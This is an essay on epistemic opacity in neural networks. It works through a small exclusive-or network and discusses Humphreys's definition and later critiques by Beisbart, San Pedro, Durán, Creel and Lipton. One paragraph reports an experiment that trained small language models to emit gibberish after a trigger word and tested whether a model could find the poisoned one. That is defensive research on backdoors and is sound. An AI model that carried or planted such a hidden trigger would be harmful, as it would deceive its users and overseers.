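# Epistemic Transparency and the Opacity of Neural Networks: Understanding a System's State and Its Process over Time

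## What can be read off a neural network, and what cannot

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a simple function many times. Photographs, board positions and text must first be converted into numbers. A programmer writes the general form of the calculation. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it (the weights, or parameters) until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough.

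Anyone with the file of a neural network's weights can look up any weight, yet the people who built the network often cannot say why it gives the output it gives. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Mihály Héder asks why we call something a black box if every bit of it is open to examination. He answers that people lack understanding of these systems, not access to them. The term for this is epistemic opacity. In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's sense, roughly, a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter. Epistemic transparency is the opposite, and Héder describes it as a feature of a system that allows human understanding and oversight.

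Neural networks are hard to read partly because of their size. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download, has about 27 billion weights, judging by its name. A person reading one weight per second, without sleep, would need more than 850 years to read them all. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as much smaller than the largest open models tested. But most of the distinctions that matter already appear in a network with eight weights.

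### A network small enough to work by hand

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) use a small network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a function. Here the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

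In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that a single simple unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Such a unit draws one straight line through the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two units feeding a third are enough:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$$

with $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = -2$. The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ form a layer, which people call hidden because it lies between the input and the output. The values that units take on a given input are their activations, and working through the layers from input to output is a forward pass. For the input (1,1), the forward pass gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, so $y = 2 - 2 = 0$. The table has all four inputs, with two further columns for the training step below.

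| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ with $v = (1, -2)$ | $y$ with $v = (1, -1.5)$ | $y$ after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Jurafsky and Martin point out that the hidden layer merges (0,1) and (1,0) into the same pair of activations, which makes the last step easy. They describe the hidden layer as forming a representation of the input. Merging the two cases also loses the information about which input was the 1, so nothing later in the network depends on it.

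Jurafsky and Martin simply stipulate these weights, whereas real networks start from small random ones and learn the rest. To see a step of learning, set $v_2$ to −1.5. Three of the inputs still come out right, since $h_2$ is 0 for them, but (1,1) now gives 0.5 where the target $t$ is 0. Training needs one number for how bad this is, the loss, which in this example is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 = 0.125$. Gradient descent works out how fast the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

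$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = (y - t)\,h_i$$

Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and only $v_1$ and $v_2$ change. The gradient is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for $v_1$ and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for $v_2$, so $v_1$ goes from 1 to 0.9 and $v_2$ from −1.5 to −1.55. The output for (1,1) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the output for (1,0) falls from the correct value of 1 to 0.9.

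The weight $v_1$ already had the value that exclusive-or needs and $v_2$ was wrong, yet $v_1$ moved twice as far. The rule divides the correction in proportion to each hidden unit's activity on this input, which was 2 for the first unit and 1 for the second, regardless of which weight a person would blame. Summed over all four inputs, the loss still fell from 0.125 to about 0.041, so the step was an improvement by the only measure that training uses. More steps on (1,1) alone would each halve the remaining error, and the weights would approach 0.8 and −1.6, which give 0 for (1,1) but 0.8 instead of 1 for (1,0). Only examples of the other inputs can bring $v_1$ back to 1, and the order of the examples also affects the weights. One step on (1,1) and then one on (1,0) ends with $v_1$ at 0.91, while the reverse order ends with 0.9.

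A normal training run also changes the weights into the hidden layer. Their gradients include extra factors from the chain rule. For the weight from $x_1$ to $h_2$, the gradient is the error of 0.5 multiplied by $v_2$, the slope of ReLU (1 here) and $x_1$, which gives −0.75. Backpropagation is the algorithm that carries these factors back through any number of layers.

### Two meanings of "state", and three processes

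The word "state" can mean two things in such a network. The parameter state is all the weights and biases at one moment. The activation state is the values that the units take at one point in processing a particular input, such as $h = (2, 1)$ on (1,1). A printout of the file holds only the parameter state. Activations exist only when the network is run on an input, and a different input generally produces different activations. The two states can also change independently. The training step above changed the parameter state but none of the hidden activations, because the weights into the hidden layer stayed the same.

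The parameter state determines what the network computes, but different parameter states can compute the same function. Doubling the weights and the bias going into $h_2$ and halving $v_2$ changes four numbers in the printout but leaves the output the same for every input. Jurafsky and Martin similarly note that infinitely many sets of weights let a single unit compute the same logical function. The parameter state also does not determine how it was reached. The pair (0.9, −1.55) may have come from one training step starting at (1, −1.5) or been typed in by somebody.

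Three processes connect these states. When the network computes an output, activations pass from layer to layer while the weights stay fixed. Training moves the network from one parameter state to the next. Updating after release replaces the parameters of a system already in use. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Søgaard's distinction between opacity about a network's outputs and opacity about its training.

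An update to a released network may use exactly the same arithmetic as training, but it affects people who already use the network. Suppose the owner of the exclusive-or network releases it with $v_2 = -1.5$ and later repairs it with the single step above. A user who only ever enters (1,0) sees a correct answer become slightly wrong and cannot see why. Goworek and colleagues similarly caution that the proprietary models they tested may change, so their results describe the versions available in November 2026.

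Computing and training are also not always separate. *Learning Long Context at Inference*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a method that updates some of a language model's weights once every 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while the model processes a long text. A printout of the weights made before the model processes a document is therefore out of date by the end of it.

### Knowing, explaining, grasping

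Someone who enters (1,1) and gets 0 knows that the network returns 0 for (1,1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes this sort of knowledge, which is easy to get and can come in isolated pieces, from understanding, which is harder to get and concerns connections. A printed file of weights gives a reader many isolated pieces of knowledge.

An explanation gives a reason. In this case, $h_2$ becomes active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the 2 from $h_1$. Understanding is a state of a person, so a textbook can contain an explanation that nobody understands. The feeling of understanding is unreliable evidence that a person understands, and the philosopher of science Carl Hempel worried that poor explanations give people that feeling.

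Many philosophers use the verb "grasp" for what understanding adds. For Alison Hills, accepting a "because" on a teacher's word is not enough to grasp it. One must also be able to work with the relation between the parts and draw further inferences from it. Stephen Grimm connects grasping with anticipation, so that a person who grasps a structure can tell how a change in one part would affect the others, if at all. The exclusive-or network allows a fair test of this. A person who grasps the network can tell, without redoing the table, that raising $v_2$ to −1.5 affects only (1,1). The same person can see that lowering $v_1$ will worsen the output for both (0,1) and (1,0), because both reach the output through $h_1$ alone.

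Some philosophers don't think grasping is anything special. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities, such as keeping track of the truth when circumstances change, and Kareem Khalifa regards the abilities involved in understanding as those of normal scientific practice. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but also asks how the act of grasping differs from the mental act typical of knowledge. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* takes up a view with roots in Aristotle, that a person moves from knowing that something happened to understanding why by learning its cause.

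For neural networks the dispute probably matters less than it seems. If understanding is knowledge of causes, it requires knowing what depends on what, which the list of weights does not state explicitly. The weights do determine every dependency, so a computer can use them to calculate any case. But a person who has the computer calculate case after case gains more isolated facts and may still be unable to predict the next result.

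Jonathan Lear, writing about Aristotle, describes understanding a thing as knowing in a deep sense "what it is and how it has come to be". A person can want either kind of knowledge about a network. "Synchronic transparency" is shorthand for a person's grasp of what the system's parts are, what they do and what they represent at one moment. "Process transparency" is shorthand for a person's grasp of how one state leads to the next, in computing an output, in training or across updates. Both are relative to a person, as Héder insists about transparency generally, so a system may be transparent to its engineers but opaque to its users.

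### How much the weights give away

Experiments from November 2026 bear directly on how much a reader can learn from a network's parameter state alone, though most of the readers were language models.

Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to write out the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a bat-and-ball video game. Astra left all but 4% of the weights at zero. They then had two models translate the network back into ordinary code without running it. Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In both translations, two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. This is about as much synchronic transparency as one could ask for, but the network was a program to begin with. A network trained on the same game by reinforcement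 learning (trial and error with rewards) has nearly all nonzero weights, with a median size of 0.08, and comes with no design notes.

Astra recovered less from trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained some on games they chose and asked Astra what each network did. For Whac-A-Mole, in which a player hits moles as they pop out of holes, Astra located the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it; the player actually hits moles with the "do nothing" action. People can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer, so much of what Astra recovered was easy to find.

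Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, every weight of several image classifiers as plain text. Each classifier had about 125,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model did well at local arithmetic. For networks whose training Ahmed had stopped after three updates, it inferred that there had been about three from running averages stored alongside the weights, so a parameter state can sometimes contain evidence of its history. It also noticed that the output weights of one network separate four of the ten outputs from the other six. These groups are the vehicles and the animals of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

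Then Ahmed reordered the outputs. The model correctly found the new grouping but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it kept assigning names in the collection's usual order. Output 2, for example, is normally "bird" and was now "airplane". No label in the file ties output 2 to either. That link depends on the training images and the names people gave them, so a reader who has only the weights must reconstruct it or guess. These tests were mostly single runs of one model with no tools, so they show little about what a team of researchers with proper tools could do. But because the model was given the whole network, they do make it implausible that size alone is the obstacle.

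Comparing two parameter states is no easier. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small language models. In each pair, they had trained one model to produce gibberish after a trigger word. When they had mixed the bad examples in throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs. When they had added the examples in extra training at the end, which is closer to an update, Astra identified it in 7 of 10 runs, too few to rule out chance. It never found the trigger word in either case.

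The training procedure is much easier to follow than the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. They think people currently understand networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn, and much more shallowly through the properties they end up with. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, make the same distinction. They consider the training procedure transparent, since its rules are known and its code is readable, but the trained network opaque, because nobody can survey its weights and follow how they produce an output, even though the weights can be inspected.

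The training procedure is known, but knowing it gives only limited process transparency. The update rule for the exclusive-or network fits on one line, and a person can know it by heart without expecting $v_1$ to leave its correct value on the first step. Predicting this also requires the current weights, the example and its activations. A reader can supply all of these on paper when there are eight numbers, but nobody can do so for 27 billion weights and a long sequence of examples.

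## The definition of epistemic opacity, from 2004

Philosophers developed the standard definition of epistemic opacity for computer simulations, which trace how a system such as the climate changes over time by calculating approximate solutions to equations. Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004). He wrote that in many simulations the relation between the first and last states is opaque because most steps in between "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*).

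Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* cites the same book's definition of transparency as a person's "ability to decompose the process between model inputs and outputs into modular steps". Each step must be methodologically acceptable, alone and together with the others. Humphreys was thinking of a mathematician solving an equation on paper, where each line follows from the one before. The exclusive-or network is also transparent by this definition. As its formulas are written, one forward pass takes eight operations (four additions or subtractions, two uses of ReLU and two multiplications), and a person can check them all in under a minute.

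The definition that most later writers quote comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which they usually date to its print year, 2009. It was a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys thought they raise a large one, the "anthropocentric predicament": how can humans understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities? A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t, on this definition, if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". With $R(P)$ for the relevant elements of a process $P$, this comes to:

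$$P \text{ is opaque to } X \text{ at } t \iff \text{there is an } e \in R(P) \text{ that } X \text{ does not know at } t$$

Under a second, stronger definition, a process is essentially opaque to X if X, by its nature, cannot know every relevant element of the process.

### The definition clause by clause

The first clause restricts opacity to processes. Humphreys insists that code in a file becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it. San Pedro (2020) concludes from this, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that algorithms, equations and theorems are not opaque in themselves, although a process that uses them may be. By the same reasoning, a file of weights is not opaque in Humphreys's sense, but computing an output with those weights may be, and so may the training that produced them.

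Writers on machine learning sometimes apply the definition less strictly. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, apply it to trained models because training adjusts too many weights for anyone to monitor directly, and because nobody can easily inspect the final model to see exactly how it works. The first reason concerns a process, but the second concerns a parameter state, which the definition covers only indirectly, through the computations that the state makes possible.

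Under this definition, a process is opaque "relative to" an agent, so opacity is a relation between the two. Greif distinguishes two ways the agent matters. Individuals differ in what they know about a process and what they want from it, and kinds of agent differ in how much information they can handle and how complex it can be. Philosophers still often call simulations opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests reading such statements as meaning opaque to a human or a scientist with average abilities.

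The word "all" makes a process opaque even to a person who knows every relevant element except one. It also means that a process can be essentially opaque even if each of its elements is easy to know. For example, a weather model involves too many multiplications for anyone to check them all, although anyone with a pencil can check any single one.

In the definition, "at t" refers to the time of the person's knowledge, while the process to be known takes place over its own period of time. A student who has never heard of ReLU cannot follow the exclusive-or network on Monday but can on Tuesday, after reading a textbook, even if the forward pass finished on Sunday. The process itself stayed the same, but it went from opaque to transparent for this student because, as San Pedro puts it, the agent's state of knowledge changed. Essential opacity depends on the agent's nature, which San Pedro assumes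 stays the same, so it isn't tied to a particular time and no amount of reading removes it.

The definition also requires knowledge of all the elements at one time. Suppose a person checks a long calculation line by line from nine o'clock until noon. For the calculation to be transparent to them at noon, they must still know the first line, at least from memory. The definition does not specify whether having signed-off notes would count as knowing it. This question matters because Humphreys requires synchronic knowledge (everything known at t) of a process that happens in sequence.

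In simulations, Humphreys distinguishes the time a computer takes to work out the consequences of a model from the time the results represent. A climate simulation may run for weeks and represent a century. Some computations, such as the exclusive-or network's, represent no passage of time, but every computation takes time to run. Humphreys traces opacity to this running time.

### Would a slower computation be transparent?

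Humphreys's 2004 book traces opacity to running time, in a passage that Durán quotes in full in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*. Humphreys argues that if we slowed a computation down until a human could, in principle, examine every step, the process would become transparent. This would hold even for a computationally irreducible process, one whose result can only be reached by going through the steps. He therefore calls the practical need for speed "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area". Humans cannot get around that need, so Humphreys concludes that computational science must give up insisting on transparency. Durán starts from the same passage in replacing transparency with reliability.

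Speed alone cannot cause opacity, though. A computer may run through the exclusive-or network's eight operations in far less than a millionth of a second, and the process is still transparent to anyone who redoes them on paper. If the language model Qwen3.8-27B uses each of its roughly 27 billion weights once for each token it produces, a person checking one multiplication per second would need more than 400,000 years to check an answer of 500 tokens. Slowing the model down to that pace would make it transparent to someone who could live that long and remember every step. San Pedro quotes Wendy Parker, another philosopher of simulation, who says more simply that the steps are too numerous.

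Humphreys's "need for speed" is probably best read as a combination of the two, since there are many steps and people need the result soon. Humphreys points out that a weather model would be useless for prediction if its simulation took a million years to run. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) builds the deadline into the definition by describing opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide. On this version, the same computation could be opaque to a doctor with ten minutes but not to an investigator with a year, even if they are equally clever.

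The thought experiment also fits awkwardly with Humphreys's 2008 warning against arguments about what is possible "in principle". Humphreys called it a philosophical fantasy to imagine a computer that calculates every state in no time, and a human who examines every step of a slowed-down simulation is a similar idealisation. It can still help to locate the cause of the problem, provided nobody treats it as a solution. Greif also reads "essential" in a practical sense, to mean that an agent has no realistic way to get past its real-world limits. Beisbart reports that Newman (2016) thinks the opacity of simulations is not essential, because good software construction may avoid it. *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon* separates "fundamental" opacity from contingent kinds that people might overcome, and asks whether high-energy physics, which relies on both simulations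 and machine learning, contains any fundamental opacity.

The exclusive-or network with $v_2$ set to −1.5 suggests that a person could check every step of a process without understanding it. Each operation on the input (1,1) is correct, but the output of 0.5 is wrong for exclusive-or. A person can verify all the arithmetic without noticing that $h_2$ is there to cancel $h_1$, and so not know which weight to repair.

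Humphreys's own paper contains a better-known example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg said the computer would produce only a mountain of tape, and we would still have to work out how to recognise the turbulence, entropy or temperature in it. Humphreys uses the passage to show that people need new, higher-level descriptions to capture what emerges from some simulations. But the example also counts against the slowing-down argument, because a reader with unlimited time for the tape would know every step and still lack the concept of temperature.

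Greif offers a reason why this should be common with computers. In a traditional scientific model, people choose the parts for their resemblance to something in the phenomenon. A computer uses the same few elementary operations to model anything computable, so an addition in a climate model looks like an addition in a model of a bank. What the model represents becomes apparent only when someone interprets the output, so a reader may be unable to learn it from the steps, even if every step is correct.

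Humphreys could answer that transparency always required the steps to be acceptable in combination, and seeing how steps combine may well involve understanding. But the slowing-down argument only gives the imagined human time to examine each step. If "in combination" means only that each step correctly uses earlier results, this person has transparency without much understanding. If it means seeing why the steps together produce this sort of result, extra time may not be enough, especially for an irreducible process, where no shorter account of the result exists.

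### Which elements, and what it takes to know them

In 2021, Beisbart criticized the definition, starting with the two terms its meaning most depends on, "know" and "epistemically relevant elements". Knowing an element of a computation could mean knowing that it exists, what its function is, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct, and the definition doesn't specify which. For example, someone can know that $h_2$ in the exclusive-or network returned 1 on the input (1,1), and that 1 was correct, without knowing what the unit is for.

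Humphreys says in a footnote that relevance depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Beisbart replies that kinds of process have nothing epistemic about them. People investigate the same process with different aims, and those aims make an element relevant. But if relevance depended on each person's own interests, a process would oddly stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

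Beisbart then argues that the definition fails to give the result Humphreys wanted, whether one divides a simulation into large or small elements. If the elements are few and large, such as the calculation of the model's state at each simulated date, they are clearly relevant. But scientists see their results in the output and so know quite a lot about them, and the simulation no longer looks opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know all of them, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys had noted in 2004 that leaving out details can increase understanding, and scientists use instruments without knowing much about what happens inside them.

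The same choice arises for neural networks, with less guidance. The exclusive-or network can be described as one function, three units or eight operations, and the three units are the most useful description for someone who wants to repair it. A large trained network does not come with a division of the right size. Durán's list of the elements of an algorithm ranges from variables, function calls and conditional statements to the practices and metrics of the people who use it. Creel in 2020 and Zednik in 2021 gave more specific accounts of what a person has to know.

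Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed a solution in 2018. They define a process as opaque to an agent who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification, and they treat a simulation as a long argument from starting conditions and model assumptions to a result. The term "survey" comes from a dispute about mathematics. Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can check it by hand, and he denied that the proof of the four-colour theorem was surveyable, because a computer had to establish a property of more than 1,000 configurations. On Beisbart's reading, this definition removes both unclarities. To know a step is to check that it is correct, and the size of the steps no longer matters, because a typical simulation cannot be checked in full by hand, however it is divided.

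The repair leaves two difficulties. First, Paul Teller objected to Tymoczko that the mathematicians who produced the proof did survey all the configurations, with the help of a computer, and Beisbart notes that one could say the same about simulations. How much opacity there is then depends on whether a person's tools count as part of the person. Second, "correct" here means only that the results follow from the inputs and the model. The network with $v_2 = -1.5$ is fully surveyable and correct in this sense, but it gives the wrong answer.

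Beisbart concludes that both definitions are too narrow, because a simulation can be opaque for reasons other than having too many computations to check by hand. He proposes starting from the everyday idea of something that is hard to see through. A method is more opaque the more difficult it is for people to know and understand why it produces its outcomes. Because this definition includes understanding, checking every step no longer guarantees transparency. The definition also allows comparisons between methods. It is less precise than Humphreys's, under which a person either knows an element or doesn't. Difficulty needs a standard, and a long calculation is difficult in a different way from an unfamiliar concept. Still, Beisbart's definition handles the molecules in the glass of water much better than one based only on the number of known steps.

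### Degrees of opacity

San Pedro keeps Humphreys's definitions and argues that they allow for degrees of opacity. A process seems to become less opaque to a person who learns more about it. At any given time, it seems less opaque to an expert than to a beginner, and one process can be more opaque than another to the same person. Essential opacity is then a lower limit, because an agent's own capacities restrict how far it can reduce the opacity of some processes.

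San Pedro's main example is a pendulum. For a pendulum of length $L$ swinging at an angle $\theta$ under gravity $g$, the equation of motion is:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0$$

Standard analytic methods do not solve this equation, so a scientist chooses an algorithm, has a computer calculate the motion numerically and plots the result. On Humphreys's view that process is essentially opaque to humans. For small swings, however, $\sin\theta$ is nearly equal to $\theta$, and after the replacement a person can solve the equation on paper:

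$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cos\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\, t\right)$$

San Pedro calls this second process fully transparent and concludes that computer simulations are not necessarily opaque. Expert knowledge, in this case a mathematical approximation, can reduce opacity and sometimes remove it.

An obvious objection is that the paper solution is no longer a computer simulation. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can cover the whole practice of choosing a model, simplifying it, calculating and displaying the results, and that both methods produce a table of numbers. That is a fair use of the word, but the second calculation answers a narrower question. At 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) the replacement is off by less than 0.2%, and at 1 radian (57 degrees) by about 19%. Anyone interested in large swings still needs the numerical method, which is as opaque as before. San Pedro has shown that a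 scientist can sometimes swap an opaque process for a more transparent one, but not that the opaque process can itself be made transparent.

San Pedro also worries that expert knowledge may itself be opaque and may only hide the opacity it seems to remove. The cosine is a loose example, since most people get its values from a calculator whose steps they do not know. San Pedro does not settle this question, or how to measure degrees of opacity. The natural measure would be to count the elements that a person does not know, but the count depends on how one divides the process, so Beisbart's dilemma arises again.

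### Justification for input, procedure and output

Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023) propose a different repair in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*. They observe that Humphreys never says what it is to know an algorithm. The traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief has well-known counterexamples in which the belief is true by luck, so they work with justification directly. They use a minimal textbook description of an algorithm as a procedure that turns an input into an output. An algorithm is then opaque to a person at a time if the person lacks justification for at least one of its input, its procedure and its output.

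They formalize this in a logic of knowledge, belief and evidence. Their example is a classifier that tells photographs of dogs from other images by head shape, nose shape and whisker length. Someone enters a photograph of a cat whose head happens to match the shape for dogs.

| Component | What the person needs | How the person can fail to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | To regard it as possible that the photograph has the features that the classifier finds in it | Being convinced that a cat's head cannot match the shape of a dog's |
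| Procedure | Evidence, for every possible input, of a process that leads from it to a result | Having evidence about the cat but none about a photograph of a wolf |
| Output | Not to disbelieve the result | Seeing the classifier label the cat a dog |

The requirement for the procedure is the strongest of these because it covers every possible input. Someone who can account for one output but not the next does not meet it. The other two are rather weak. A person with no opinion about the output does not disbelieve it, which on this definition is enough to be justified about it. The output condition can also be too strict. A person who knows why the exclusive-or network returns 0.5 for (1,1) will reject 0.5 as an answer, and it would be strange to call the network opaque to that person because it made a mistake they can explain.

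The definition is of limited use for neural networks for two reasons. First, Petrolo and colleagues count both the training examples and the trained model as part of the procedure, so the definition does not distinguish ignorance about training from ignorance about how the trained model computes. Second, their classifier has named features, while the weights of a trained neural network come without such names. A person can ask whether the whiskers in the photograph are long enough because somebody has already said that the classifier checks whisker length.

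### From unknown steps to unknown representations

Humphreys returned to the subject in a manuscript called *Epistemic Opacity and Epistemic Inaccessibility*, whose opening Durán reproduces. The manuscript repeats both definitions and adds "representational opacity". Humphreys connects this with three distinctions between types of representation and regards it as an important source of opacity in some deep neural networks. Beisbart mentions that Humphreys had already applied the idea of opacity to representations in a 2017 joint paper.

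A comparison with simulations shows why networks need such an addition. A climate simulation has far too many numbers to check, but a programmer can say which are temperatures and which are pressures. Buijsman and Durán note that machine learning models in most sciences contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. A reader can confirm that one multiplication in a trained network is correct and still not know what either number stands for. Claude Opus 5.5 was in much the same position when it misnamed the reordered outputs of Ahmed's image classifier. More time per step would not have helped, because none of the steps contained the missing information.

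Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, tests how much of the trouble with machine learning the 2009 definition explains. He collects statements by working scientists and commentators who call these models opaque, and finds that they describe difficulties in achieving particular goals, such as accurately predicting a model's outcomes. He treats these difficulties as symptoms and asks whether Humphreys's opacity is the right diagnosis. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is a partial cause of the difficulties. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Weinberg described the same gap for the glass of water, except that physicists had the concept of temperature before anyone simulated a molecule.

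Beisbart leaves open two ways of using the word "opacity". It can be an umbrella term for all the difficulties people have in achieving various things with machine learning, or it can name one specific problem that is crucial to explaining those difficulties. The umbrella use fits how scientists talk, but we then learn little from calling a network opaque about what would help, such as faster checking or better concepts. The narrower use would be more informative if one factor explained most of the difficulties, but we can't assume that it does, because Beisbart already lists at least two partial causes.

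## Which parts of a network have to be transparent: the accounts of 2016 to 2022

Humphreys's definition does not specify which elements of a process a person has to know. Engineers need an answer before they can make a network more transparent, because publishing the weights, documenting the code and logging every calculation are different tasks that help different people. Between 2016 and 2022, several writers on machine learning proposed answers. Some require an understanding of the network's current state, some require an understanding of what happens when it runs, and few say much about training.

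### Secrecy, missing skills and scale

Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. First, a company or a state may keep an algorithm secret. Second, the person looking at it may lack the technical skills to read it. Third, opacity arises from the way algorithms work at the scale on which people use them. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Burrell's explanation that this third kind comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimization in very many dimensions and the scale on which humans reason and look for meaning.

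The exclusive-or network would be opaque in the first way if its owner hid its eight numbers, and in the second way to a reader who has never heard of ReLU. It is not opaque in the third way. A large language model can be opaque in all three ways, and removing one kind of opacity may leave the others in place. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, so its parameter state is public, but a developer who publishes weights can still keep the training data and checkpoints private.

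Secrecy and a lack of skills can each prevent a person from understanding a network's state or its process. Burrell expected no single remedy. In a passage that dataethics.eu reproduces, she recommends some combination of regulation or audits, more transparent alternatives such as open source, and education for the public and for the people who write the code. None of these reduces the size of a network with 27 billion weights. Later philosophers of science mostly worked on this remaining problem, and Creel explicitly considers only the opacity that skilled people with full access still face.

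### Stepping through a model and taking it in at once

In 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed another division, which Beisbart and Räz (2022) describe in *Philosophy of science at sea*. Lipton first separates transparency from post-hoc methods, which examine how a trained model's outputs depend on its inputs without explaining how the model works. He then distinguishes three versions of transparency, two concerning the model and one concerning how it learns.

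A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The exclusive-or network is easily simulatable, but Qwen3.8-27B is not, because computing even a single token would take a person centuries. Simulatability concerns a process, the computation of one output.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The original exclusive-or network meets this requirement because a person can say what each hidden unit and output weight does. After the training step in the first section, however, the output weights are 0.9 and −1.55. The network is exactly as simulatable as before, but nothing about exclusive-or explains why a weight should be 0.9. It is 0.9 because a gradient step moved it from 1, and a language model has billions of weights like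 this. So a test that seems to concern only the parameter state may also require some history when the network has been trained.

Lipton's third version, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. The exclusive-or network passes this test too. A language model may also pass it while failing the other two, because the rules for training language models are publicly known in outline. Creel notes that mathematicians have proved guarantees about how perceptrons (simple early networks) perform and what they can learn, but that such results rarely apply to the deep networks used in practice.

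Creel also thinks that simulatability is the wrong standard. A program might have one path that anyone can follow, such as a failure that leads straight to an error message, and many others that nobody can. Someone who traced one output would then learn little about the system as a whole. This objection doesn't apply to the exclusive-or network, because it has only four inputs and the table in the first section traces them all. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts. Creel concludes that people need to know how the parts of a system relate to each other. Without that knowledge, someone who tried to follow every path couldn't tell whether any were left.

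Lipton defines simulatability as being able to "contemplate the entire model at once", and Creel replies that this is meaningfully different from stepping through it. The philosopher John Zerilli similarly distinguishes a model that a person can contemplate all at once from one that a person can only inspect step by step. A person can do both with the exclusive-or network, but can only inspect a language model step by step, and in practice only in small stretches.

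This contrast is about how a person knows something rather than what they know, so it is independent of the distinction between synchronic and process transparency. Someone can grasp a process all at once, by seeing that two 1s add up to 2 and that $h_2$ then cancels the result, and can inspect a state step by step, by reading a printout of the weights number by number.

Creel finds a related ambiguity in Humphreys. Taken literally, his later definition appears to require only that a person identify the relevant elements, as one might identify the parts of a stopped clock. But his explanations still describe stepping from input to output, so Creel treats Humphreys's earlier and later definitions as equivalent. If identifying the elements were enough, and the elements were the weights, a printout of the weights would make a network largely transparent.

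### Algorithm, code and run

Creel's own division, published in 2020, was partly a response to physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million particle collisions per second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Physicists were considering deep networks for this sorting, and some wanted to understand whatever would be throwing away most of their evidence. Creel distinguishes:

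- functional transparency, which is knowing which algorithm a program carries out;
- structural transparency, which is knowing how the code carries it out;
- run transparency, which is knowing the program as it ran in one particular instance, including the hardware and the input data.

For the exclusive-or network, the algorithm adds the inputs and then subtracts twice the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Knowing the structure means knowing that two hidden units do this and how they are connected. A programmer could implement the same algorithm with other weights, or in one line of ordinary code without any units.

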